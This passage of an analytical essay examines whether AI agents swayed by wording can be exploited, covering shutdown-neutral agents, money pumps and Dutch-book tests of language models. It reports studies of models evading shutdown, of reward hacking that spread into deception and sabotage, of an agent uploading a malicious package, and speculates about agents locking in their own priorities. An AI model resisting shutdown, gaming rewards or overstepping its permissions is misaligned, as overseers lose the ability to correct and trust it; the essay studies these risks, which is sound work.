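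An agent that tossed a coin over whether to resist shutdown would be little use as a safeguard. Thornley answers that competent agents in the real world choose between lotteries rather than runs of certain length, because whatever they do, there is some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. He then adds a condition that he expects any competent agent to meet. It won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it doesn't rank, just as a customer with no favourite ice cream flavour won't bribe the shop to bias a prize wheel of flavours.

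In his main example, a paperclip-making agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so it always allows shutdown. An agent would prefer to resist only if it counted the higher chance of a late shutdown as a gain.

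The rule doesn't cover every case. An agent might build its factory on top of the off switch because the site was convenient. Or it might reason that if it resisted and survived, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the second period. Resisting would then be worse in the first column and better in the second, so the rule wouldn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a weak attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his numerical version, the attempt raises the agent's chance of running longer by 0.01 percentage points.

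These gaps are quite different from being swayed by wording. They concern when the agent stops, and the agent must stay neutral about that under every description. If "you will be shut down at noon" left it neutral but "you will stop running at noon" made it resist, the safeguard would fail. Choosing at random doesn't violate description invariance either, provided the probabilities are the same under each wording. Unlike the agent with the tickets, Thornley's agent never pays to switch back and forth, because it pays nothing to move between outcomes it doesn't rank. His proposal gives up completeness but depends on description invariance, at least where shutdown is concerned.

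Another deliberate departure from maximising expected value has the same dependence. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes agents with absolute constraints, such as never interfering with an off switch, that no amount of value can override. Since almost every act carries some tiny risk of violating a constraint, the agent rounds very small expected violations down to zero. Barrington points out that a plan certain to kill someone would be forbidden, but if the agent split it into many acts that each carried a small share of the risk, every act might pass. He suggests rounding less generously once an agent has taken some risk. Without a correction of this sort, anyone who could get the agent to consider a plan piece by piece could get it to violate the constraint.

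In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained Thornley's pattern into two small language models by reducing the reward whenever a model repeated its choice of run length. Training lowered Qwen3-8B's probability of choosing the longer run from 99.5 percent to 48.7 percent, and the model still chose the best result available for each length.

The harder test used lotteries, which were absent from training. In one question, a model drafting a mayor's speech could spend effort to make a late shutdown more likely. This raised its expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowered its score by a point whether shutdown came early or late. Across 500 such questions, training reduced the average probability of sacrificing points to influence shutdown from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Thornley's theory requires zero. The Llama model also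 became less likely to delay shutdown when the delay improved its score at either time, so it had learned something broader than the intended rule. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of wording, and the training questions came from only seven templates, so it is unclear whether the neutrality would hold if shutdown were described in a new way.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents pass up large gains. In his example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while a neutral one presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues report that their coin-collecting agents were 11 to 18 percent more useful than ordinary ones on new grids, but they measure usefulness relative to the length of run the agent chose, which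 leaves out the coins lost by choosing a shorter run.

Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. His dog would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when asked. An AI agent could likewise prefer to continue and still stop when asked. Thornley doesn't deny that developers should try to train such agents. He offers neutrality as a backstop in case they fail, so he and Thorstad disagree largely about how likely developers are to fail.

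### Steering an agent with words

Developers might also want to keep agents responsive to wording because they control them with words. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that the next command would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, evaded shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt explained how to comply.

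Each of these edits gave the model new information about what people wanted or how to do it. A description-invariant agent could have responded the same way, so developers can steer an agent with instructions without letting its choices change when the same options are described differently.

In inoculation prompting, developers who expect a model to pick up a bad habit from its training data add a line to the training prompts that asks for or permits the habit, then remove the line before people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the line was removed. Because the prompt already asked for Spanish, training did less to make Spanish the model's default.

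MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Their *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then deceived people and sabotaged work in unrelated tests. Telling the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated almost every time.

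The added line changes the problem itself, because what the developer wants is part of the situation. It grants permission to cheat, so cheating now does what the developer asked instead of defying the developer. The line would merely put the cheating in a better light if the problem consisted only of the code, the tests and the reward. A purer test of framing would withhold permission in both conditions and vary only the name for the cheating, perhaps "writing code specific to the tests" in one and "hard-coding the answers" in the other.

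The model's choices during training hardly changed, since it cheated with or without the line permitting it. The line changed what the model learned from being rewarded. Description invariance constrains choices between options, so a developer could use inoculation prompting on a model whose choices satisfied it perfectly. The technique would stop working only if the model treated permission and prohibition alike, which description invariance doesn't require.

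An agent can also check whether a permission came from its operator or from a web page, and ignore it in the second case. It can't screen out framings this way, because an equivalent description is just as true whoever writes it. A developer who relied on the phrase "lives saved" to keep an agent cautious would lose control as soon as the agent read a page that counted deaths, because the last description the agent reads before choosing is the one that influences its choice.

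### How the protection could fail

An agent whose priorities shift from task to task can still do great harm within a single task. The Claude model that uploaded a malicious package to a public repository did so in one episode, without needing a lasting goal. Suppose one wording in a hundred gives an agent dangerous priorities. Over 1,000 tasks with independently chosen wordings, the chance that it never meets such a wording is about 1 in 23,000. Shifts in priorities that cancel out over many small steps do not protect against a single irreversible step.

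*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore asks how much influence a system has on its surroundings, regardless of its coherence. In a related concession, Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grew tenfold while that fraction fell from 80 to 40 percent, the agent would still be five times as effective. He does see one advantage in incoherence, because it shows up throughout development, while a coherent agent with a bad goal might cooperate until it no longer had to.

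The wavering also may not last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell model an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of parts, each with its own priorities and the power to veto a change. They argue that the parts can often do better by agreeing in advance on a joint policy, under which each gives way where it has little at stake. The group then behaves like a single agent with complete preferences.

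Their argument also applies to frames. A hospital's purchasing agent might put patients first under one wording of a proposal and the budget first under another. Buying a scanner is worth 10 points by the patient-first priorities and −2 by the budget-first ones, while refurbishing the lobby is worth 2 and −10. If each proposal is equally likely to arrive in either wording, and the agent approves it only under the patient-first one, the expected totals are 6 by the patient-first priorities and −6 by the budget-first ones. Always buying the scanner and never refurbishing the lobby, whatever the wording, scores 10 and −2, which is better by both sets of priorities.

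To adopt this policy, the agent has to consider both sets of priorities together. An agent that sees only the current frame might never do this, but more capable agents seem more likely to. Grace compares a couple sitting contentedly in a parked car with a couple who are parked because they can't agree where to go. The second couple will probably drive off once the argument ends.

Thornley considers a similar threat to his own proposal, that agents will fill the gaps in their preferences to avoid exploitation. He answers that agents can keep the gaps and still avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. This deals with sure losses, but Wentworth and Lorell appeal to gains that the agent is missing, so their argument needs a separate answer. Also, an agent with no preference between two options keeps what it has in their model but chooses at random in Thornley's.

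An agent might also settle the conflict by making one frame's priorities permanent. While in the gain frame, the agent with the tickets paid $1 to cancel an offer that it knew it would accept in the loss frame. If it could edit its own instructions or train its successor, it could cancel every such offer at once by locking in the gain frame's priorities. If it had been in the loss frame, it would have locked in the opposite priorities. A single description, perhaps written by somebody else, would then permanently fix what the agent wanted, and earlier tests that showed it wavering would no longer apply. Sohl-Dickstein allows that sufficiently intelligent systems may make themselves coherent, and suggests treating a joint rise in intelligence and coherence as a warning sign.

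A gap deliberately designed into an agent's preferences might guard against this, though accidental wavering does not. Thornley, crediting Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, notes that designers could use the same structure wherever they want an agent to have preferences within each context but none between contexts. Such an agent could care about doing its present job well and be neutral about which job it gets next, so it would give up nothing to make its present priorities permanent. Thornley doesn't apply the idea to wording. If designers did, they would have to make the agent treat equivalent descriptions as one context, or a change in wording could still move it from one job to another.

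## Does an agent swayed by wording lose anything?

The agent with the tickets was easy to exploit because it let the dealer describe every offer, kept no record of what it had given up, and never asked what the dealer would offer next. According to the argument from exploitation, losses like these will lead agents to stop responding to wording. The argument therefore depends a lot on how many of these losses a slightly more careful agent would still suffer.

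### What a framing pump needs

In the pump, the agent pays $1 to give up the gamble in the gain frame and another $1 to get it back in the loss frame. This works only if the dealer knows which ticket the agent prefers under each wording, can supply both tickets, and controls the wording. If the agent's owner or a rival dealer describes the same tickets in the other frame before the agent chooses, its answer becomes hard to predict. The dealer also needs at least two trades, because after one swap the agent just holds a ticket it wanted at the time.

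To lose, the agent must also judge each offer as if it were the only one it would ever get, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. The table shows the results of the same two offers when the agent chooses in other ways.

| How the agent chooses | First offer (gain frame) | Second offer (loss frame) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer afresh | pays $1 for the sure ticket | pays $1 for the gamble | gamble, $2 poorer |
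| Restates every offer as money kept | pays $1 for the sure ticket | refuses | sure ticket, $1 poorer |
| Restates every offer as money lost | refuses | has nothing to buy back | gamble, no poorer |
| Refuses to buy back what it gave up | pays $1 for the sure ticket | refuses | sure ticket, $1 poorer |
| Foresees both offers and its own answers | refuses | has nothing to buy back | gamble, no poorer |

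An agent that always restates offers in one form pays at most once, and for that dollar it gets the ticket it wants. Either form stops the money pump, but the form determines which ticket the agent ends up with. An agent that kept the frame of the first offer it heard would also be safe from the pump, though the dealer could still determine which ticket it chose by wording the first offer.

Keeping a record of its trades saves the agent money only if it also has a rule for using the record, such as never buying back what it has sold, or if it reviews the record after a few rounds and sees its balance falling while its tickets stay the same. Suppose the agent has recorded that it gave up the gamble and paid $1. When the dealer offers the gamble back in the loss frame, the agent would still rather have the gamble and be $2 poorer than keep the sure ticket. It can see from the record that it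 once had the gamble without paying anything, but that option is no longer available.

If a company runs many copies of a model, the dealer can also describe the tickets as gains to one copy and as losses to another. Each copy trades once and detects no inconsistency, but the company's account loses $2 a round. To prevent this, the record has to cover the whole account, and every copy has to consult it.

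An agent with foresight avoids the two-step pump, but the dealer can then charge it in advance for cancelling an offer that it knows it would accept. This works only if the agent can't decide now to refuse the offer later and then keep to that decision. Gustafsson doubts that a rational agent would keep to it, because having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. He adds that an agent that can bind itself has an option the original problem left out, and that making this option expensive could restore the problem. For software the option will often be cheap, because an operator can write a spending rule that blocks repurchases, and the dealer has no obvious way to charge for it.

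None of these habits would have helped the hospital administrator, who wasted $300,000 by paying more to "prevent a death" than to "save a life" and never bought anything back. An agent can therefore be safe from a money pump and still lose a great deal through ordinary choices that are inconsistent with each other.

### What the theorems leave open

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley, posting as EJT, denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. He calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. He writes that people working on AI safety had cited theorems for this claim for about fifteen years. He went through those theorems and found none with that conclusion. If he is right, a defender of the exploitation argument can't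 set this particular pump aside on the grounds that mathematics guarantees some loss or other.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not address what an agent loses by breaking one of the theorem's axioms. Neither does Leonard Savage's similar theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies for acting on observations, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

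Money-pump arguments go further than these theorems, but only with extra assumptions. Gustafsson gives one for completeness, and his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. So if the first argument fails against an agent with incomplete preferences, the others fail against it too. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. The agent pays a fixed price to avoid a risk, no matter how small the risk becomes, but this isn't a guaranteed loss.

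Description invariance isn't an axiom of these theorems, so they support it even less directly. Beliefs are a partial exception, because an agent that puts two different prices on the same event is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. The mathematical case for invariance is therefore stronger for an agent's probabilities than for its choices between a safe option and a gamble.

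Several people who commented on Thornley's post thought he was quarrelling over a word. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because real elections may not meet the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem, the best-known one. Another objection was that hardly anyone believed the claim he attacked, since a powerful AI could obviously violate the axioms only in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation, however unlikely.

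A more interesting reply was that an agent that avoids money pumps by remembering its past choices will look, from the outside, exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley responded that nobody can predict an agent's behaviour without some view of what its preferences are about. For example, an agent might pay to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money and will probably stop, but if it cares about the sequence of swaps, it is getting what it wants and will carry on.

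### A policy for agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's counterexample is an agent that never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent owns a Fabergé egg and has no preference between the egg and its wedding album, even if one of them comes with a $1 fee. A dealer offers the album for the egg, and then offers the egg back for the album and $1. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, so without the policy it might accept both and end up with the egg and $1 less. With the policy, it refuses the second trade because it has already turned down the egg without the fee. Refusing leaves it no worse off by its own preferences, since it doesn't prefer the egg with the fee to the album.

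The policy never forces such an agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can work backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy then forbids B because B is worse than A. The agent has to take C, which goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

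John Wentworth had earlier proposed a stricter policy, under which the agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This also protects the egg, but it can miss good trades. If the dealer was going to offer the album for the egg and then the egg plus $1 for the album, Wentworth's agent would refuse the first trade and never get the extra dollar.

Gustafsson would object that the policy lets a sunk cost influence the agent. Once the agent has given up the egg, it can no longer have the egg without a fee, and he thinks only the options that remain should guide a rational choice. The mistake must then lie in the first trade, which exposed the agent to the risk of paying for what it already had. He concludes that a rational agent takes precautions against such risks, and uses the precautions to build a pump. The agent holds the egg and knows that the dealer will make these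 offers in order, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Keep the egg for a $1 fee.
2. Keep the egg for a $2 fee.
3. Take the album for free.
4. Choose between the album for a $1 fee and the egg for free.

At the last offer, the agent might choose either item. If it chose the album, it would pay for something it could have had free at the third offer, so as a precaution it would take the free album then. At the second offer, its choice would therefore be between the egg for $2 and the free album, and again it might choose either. Since it might end up paying $2, it pays $1 at the start as a precaution. Yet it could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing the first three offers and choosing the egg at the end.

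Thornley's agent avoids paying by turning down the first offer, which rules out the second. If it also turns down the free album, it won't later take the album for a fee. Gustafsson might call this irrational, but he is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on predicting what agents will do. Thornley seems to have the stronger position on what agents will do, since the policy is easy to state, saves money and never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

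Commenters pointed out that the policy has drawbacks. It requires memory, and it depends on others accepting a refusal, which a wolf won't do when a sheep refuses to be eaten.

### When the old option comes back in new words

The policy protects an agent against rewording only if the agent recognises an option that it has already turned down. Suppose the agent with the tickets adopts the policy and records that it gave up "a 40 percent chance of keeping everything". The dealer then offers it "a 60 percent chance of losing everything" for $1. If the agent compares only the wording, it finds no match and buys the gamble back. To avoid this, it has to record the ticket itself or restate both descriptions in the same form. Either way, it has to treat equivalent descriptions alike, an ability that the policy can't replace even though it can replace complete preferences.

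The agent only has to compare each new offer with the options it has turned down, which requires less than full description invariance. It never has to settle which ticket it prefers. If the tickets carry serial numbers, the agent can match the numbers without understanding the odds. Matching is harder when the options are plans or policies without serial numbers.

The agent with the tickets also loses the guarantee that the policy never goes against its preferences, because Thornley's proof applies to preferences that stay the same from one offer to the next. The owner of the egg gives up nothing by refusing to buy it back. But the agent with the tickets strictly prefers the gamble once it hears the loss frame, so following the policy would mean acting against that preference.

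### What complete protection costs

A capable agent might also decide that complete protection isn't worthwhile, because it loses nothing from a weakness that nobody exploits. To profit from an agent's odd preferences about a rare mineral, for example, somebody has to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and have some of the mineral to trade.

An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still be exploited in most of the ways people exploit each other, such as by fraud, by threats or by someone with better information. A seller who wanted a shopping agent's money could reword a product page, but could equally well invent a good review.

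Some successful institutions seem to tolerate this kind of weakness. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If three directors rank three plans as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, a majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and another prefers Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the danger is small or because voting has other advantages.

Staying consistent also takes effort that an agent could put into something else, such as learning more about the market it trades in. Suppose, for illustration, that one offer in 1,000 is an earlier option reworded, and that failing to notice this costs the agent $1. The expected loss is a tenth of a cent per offer, so a check that costs one cent in computing isn't worth running. If failing to notice costs $1,000, the expected loss is $1 per offer, and the agent should run the check every time.

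An agent that designs its own successor may have another reason not to fix an inconsistency. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor would have to drop one of these preferences, and might rank A above C. The successor would then give something up to get A instead of C, even though its maker prefers C.

These considerations are weaker for software in one respect. Anyone with access to a model can try thousands of wordings on it and keep the ones that work, while a con artist usually gets one conversation with a stranger. People may therefore soon exploit a weakness in a popular model that would stay hypothetical in a person.

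So the pressure from exploitation probably makes advanced agents harder to exploit, but not unexploitable. The effect should be strongest in situations that they meet often and where somebody can profit from their mistakes. This suggests that framing will rarely fool them about everyday prices but will sway them more easily on unusual choices.

### Dutch books against language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a dealer could win by betting against language models' forecasts. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. They then asked for the probability that the return would fall within each combination of one, two or three ranges, which makes 14 questions. The models answered each question in a separate session, without access to their other answers.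 Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and computed the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the return falling in either of them. A dealer could buy a $1 ticket on each range from the model for a total of $0.7833, and sell the model a $1 ticket on the combined range for $0.8167. The payouts cancel, so the dealer keeps about 3.3 cents on the three tickets, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

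The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. A model can easily prevent small profits by adding a margin of one cent on each side of its estimates. This would cut its loss by a cent per dollar staked, enough to eliminate the profit against GPT-OSS-120B for roughly 94 of the 100 pairs. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents, which would make it miss many good trades.

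Most of these bets exploit probabilities that don't add up correctly, rather than two descriptions of one event. But Andrews and Sarkar also found that irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Telling it that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning, or had a phone battery at 70 percent, significantly raised the guaranteed profit, and the most disruptive remarks raised it about tenfold. Averaging several answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of the answers were identical across five runs. Asking all 14 questions at once removed almost all the incoherence.

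Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested description invariance more directly. They wrote ten pairs of questions, each meant to describe one future event in two ways, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B. A model that gives two different probabilities for one event is exposed to the same sure loss as the agent that bet on the basketball final. The researchers ran similar tests with events and their opposites, and with series of increasingly demanding thresholds.

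When each question was asked in a separate chat, most combinations of model and test produced violations more than half the time. Gemini gave a 3 percent chance to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, and 10 percent to a death toll that would "reach four figures". If it bought a ticket paying $1 on the second wording and sold one on the first, both at its own odds, it would lose seven cents whatever happened. Gemma gave 20 and 10 percent, so the same rewording moved the two models in opposite directions.

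The questions in some pairs are not strictly equivalent. In one pair, one question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen could consistently rate blocking as more likely. Gemini and Gemma both rated striking down as more likely, which is inconsistent because a court that strikes down a rule also blocks it. Some of the violations may be due to chance, since the models' answers could vary between runs and Filbry and colleagues counted any difference as a violation.

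When the model answered all the questions in a single chat and could see its earlier answers, violations across all three tests fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. These results are close to those of the record-keeping agent in the table, and access to earlier answers seems to explain most of the drop. A dealer could get around this by opening a new chat for each offer, so the researchers recommend that AI systems carry an explicit set of beliefs from one conversation to the next. A model that only repeats its first number is also consistent but no more accurate, and whoever asks first can influence that number.

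Filbry and colleagues did not report the size of the violations, reasoning that a dealer can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. That assumes the agent will accept higher stakes and charges no margin. If the agent does charge a margin, the size of the violations per dollar matters a good deal, and the stock forecasts are more informative about this.

Incoherence can also affect an agent's decisions when nobody is betting against it. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose which data to collect next, and whose current forecasts don't match the average of the forecasts they expect to make afterwards. If D is the largest mismatch over all events, a dealer can guarantee a profit of up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth, or about 9 percent when D is 0.1. The incoherence often changed which data the models collected,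 but how much harm this did depended mainly on how accurate the models were. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". Their experiments did not involve framing.

None of these experiments shows a loss in a real market. Andrews and Sarkar note that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected, and Filbry and colleagues worked out which bets would have won without placing any. Andrews and Sarkar also list Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper's *Dutch books and money pumps* (2025) among proposals for repairing such weaknesses, but cite no trading losses from it. A model that answers 3 percent and then 10 percent has not agreed to trade at those prices, and might refuse if asked. A direct test would give two agents trading accounts and compare their balances after one traded with a dealer who could reword offers but add nothing to them, and the other with a dealer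 who kept to one wording.

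## Can a limited reasoner recognise equivalent descriptions?

The agent with the tickets needs only one subtraction to recognise the gamble when the dealer offers it back in new words. Other rewordings take far more work to recognise, and for some kinds of description no procedure works every time.

### An easy pair and a hard pair

Anyone who can subtract 10 from 100 can see that "of 100 patients, 90 survive the operation" and "of 100 patients, 10 die in the operation" are equivalent. Blume and colleagues give a pair whose equivalence is harder to see. Theirs is in logical symbols, but we can turn it into two travel insurance policies. The first pays $100 if the train and the bus are both late, or if the road is closed. The second pays $100 unless either the train is on time and the road is open, or the bus is on time and the road is open.

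These are the same policy. You can check this by listing all eight combinations of the three facts and confirming that both policies pay in the same five. Each extra fact doubles the list, so 100 facts give about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a trillion per second would need about 40 billion years. Software often finds shortcuts, even for large formulas, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Such a method would prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and most computer scientists doubt this.

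An agent can treat equivalent descriptions alike without comparing them. It could imagine 1,000 ways the day might go and value each insurance policy by how often it pays in them. Equivalent policies pay in the same scenarios, so the agent always values them equally, however long the wording. But it treats every scenario it left out as impossible, so it would accept almost nothing for a policy that pays only in one of those.

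An agent that rules out no combination of facts can't take this shortcut. If no combination would trigger a policy, the policy is worthless, and an invariant agent must pay nothing for it. If some combination would trigger it, the agent will pay at least a small amount. Its willingness to pay therefore reveals whether a formula can be true, and nobody knows a fast way to settle that for every formula either.

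When the descriptions are computer programs, full invariance is impossible, however long the agent computes. Suppose an agent reads a program and decides whether to buy whatever it pays out. The agent buys a program that pays $1 and declines one that runs forever without paying. Now take any program M and write a new program that runs M and then pays $1. The new program is equivalent to the one the agent buys if M eventually stops, and to the one it declines if M never stops. A fully invariant agent's choice would therefore show whether M stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

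Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. His theorem implies that an agent that always reaches a decision can be fully invariant over programs only if it makes the same decision about all of them.

### Invariance within an agent's own theory

Blume and colleagues' model requires invariance only between descriptions that are equivalent under the agent's own theory of the world. Two conditional choices are equivalent in this sense if they lead to the same action in every situation the theory allows. Blume and colleagues prove that an agent that satisfies their axioms must be indifferent between two such choices.

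The proof uses an axiom called cancellation, which applies when two equally long lists of choices lead to the same actions overall in every situation, perhaps in a different order. Under this axiom, an agent can't like every choice on the first list at least as much as the choice in the same position on the second and like one of them strictly more. Two equivalent choices form two lists of one item each, so the agent can't prefer either to the other.

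Blume and colleagues illustrate a missing equivalence with people discussing why the New York Yankees had a bad season. Someone who knows baseball understands that "weak defense" means bad pitching or poor fielding. An owner whose theory lacks this equivalence might spend money on different remedies depending on which phrase an adviser used.

The model also yields a measure of framing bias, the probability the agent gives to one description being true and the other false. If a patient thinks there is a 5 percent chance that exactly one of "90 survive" and "10 die" is true, the bias is 5 percent. An outsider who knows the statements are equivalent would put this probability at zero. Filbry and colleagues explain that this kind of failure is basic because the laws of probability apply to events, so they don't constrain probabilities that an agent attaches to descriptions instead.

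In the standard version of the model, every agent knows all the truths of logic and so treats the two insurance policies as equivalent. To represent an agent with limited time, Blume and colleagues let it consider logically impossible situations, such as one in which the first policy pays and the second doesn't. They restrict the agent to a finite set of statements, and their main theorems still hold. The agent maximises expected utility across the situations it considers possible, even though it puts different prices on two descriptions of the same policy.

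The model is so flexible that it permits an accountant to fail at subtracting 10 from 100, just as it permits one to fail at working out a formula about 100 facts. Blume and colleagues take no position on which failures are irrational. Their model also doesn't explain how an agent should act when it suspects that two descriptions are equivalent but hasn't yet proved it.

### Prices that agree in the long run

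*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies limited reasoners. It notes that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against anyone who is missing just one logical fact that the bookmaker knows. Only an agent that knew every logical truth could avoid all such bets, so the paper proposes a weaker standard.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that sets a price each day for every statement in a mathematical language. At that price it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders bet against the reasoner, using only strategies that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if, across all the outcomes that the theorems proved so far leave open, its possible losses are limited but its possible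 gains are not. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one.

In one example, the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then. Every later ticket brings a certain gain of 50 cents, so the total gain has no limit.

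Another trader compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, which is logically equivalent. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading more when the gap is wider. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it trades a tenth of a ticket on each side and makes one cent whether or not the statement is true. An endless supply of such gaps would count as exploitation by this standard, though a single one-cent gain does not. The prices of any two provably equivalent statements must therefore converge.

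A logical inductor can also learn to respect an equivalence before anyone has proved it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this for a given input is to run the program on it. For each input n, "the output is 0" and "the output is neither 1 nor 2" are equivalent, although confirming this may take years. If the probabilities of the two statements kept differing by at least some fixed amount on new inputs, a trader could bet on each difference and profit when the program finished. For large enough n, the reasoner must therefore give both statements almost the same probability by day n, however long the program takes on that input. The same holds for any sequence of equivalent pairs that a computer can generate efficiently.

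None of this constrains the prices on a particular day. A logical inductor with all its prices set to zero on day 23 would still be a logical inductor, because traders can profit from one bad day only once. The same is true of any finite number of bad days.

We also cannot calculate when the prices will become reliable. If a formula gave the day after which each provable statement's price must stay near $1, we could use it to test whether any statement is provable. We would search for a proof while watching the price, and a price that was too low after the deadline would show that no proof exists. No algorithm can decide provability for every statement, so no such formula can exist. The same reasoning rules out a computable deadline for pricing equivalent statements alike, since every theorem is equivalent to "1 + 1 = 2".

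A logical inductor might therefore keep losing money for longer than any company will exist to a dealer who rewords bets. The standard also covers only beliefs, so the agent with the tickets could meet it and still pay the dealer. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and note that it makes no decisions.

### Why a perfect predictor of text gives two answers

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) applies the idea of a limited trader to language models, limiting the number of statements in a set of bets. A trader at level 2 can bet on a statement and its negation, or on one statement in two wordings. A trader at level 3 can also bet on three related statements, such as "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". Dragonevskiy defines a model as understanding a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader at level k can guarantee a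 profit above ε per ticket traded. This definition of understanding is open to dispute, but the bets on two wordings test exactly the part of description invariance that concerns beliefs.

For any fixed k, a computer can check every allowed set of bets quickly. Without a limit on k, checking a model's prices is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula can be true. Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with finite resources can be coherent only up to some level. That goes further than the result, which is only about how hard it is to check prices. An agent can still have coherent prices. The agent that values insurance policies by 1,000 scenarios is coherent at every level, though only because it ignores all other scenarios. Agents that don't ignore scenarios in this way do seem to find it harder to be coherent when the relations between events are complex. Andrews and Sarkar found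 that language models' forecasts were less coherent when the events had richer logical relations.

Dragonevskiy's other main theorem concerns a failure unrelated to computing power. Suppose a model learns from two authors who disagree about whether river A is longer than river B. Each wrote 100 pages that answer the question, but one usually writes casually and the other formally.

| | Casual pages | Formal pages |
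|---|---|---|
| First author, who thinks A is longer | 80 | 20 |
| Second author, who thinks B is longer | 20 | 80 |
| Share of pages that give A as longer | 80% | 20% |

A model that predicted this text perfectly would give "A is longer" a probability of 80 percent after a casual question and 20 percent after a formal one. A dealer could ask formally and buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if A is longer, then ask casually and sell the model an identical ticket for 80 cents. The payouts cancel, so the dealer keeps 60 cents whichever river is longer. In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the dealer makes ρ dollars on each pair of trades.

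More text or a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 80 and 20 percent. Within each style the model is coherent, because its probabilities for A and B add up to one. Training scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the model's answers to the same question in different contexts.

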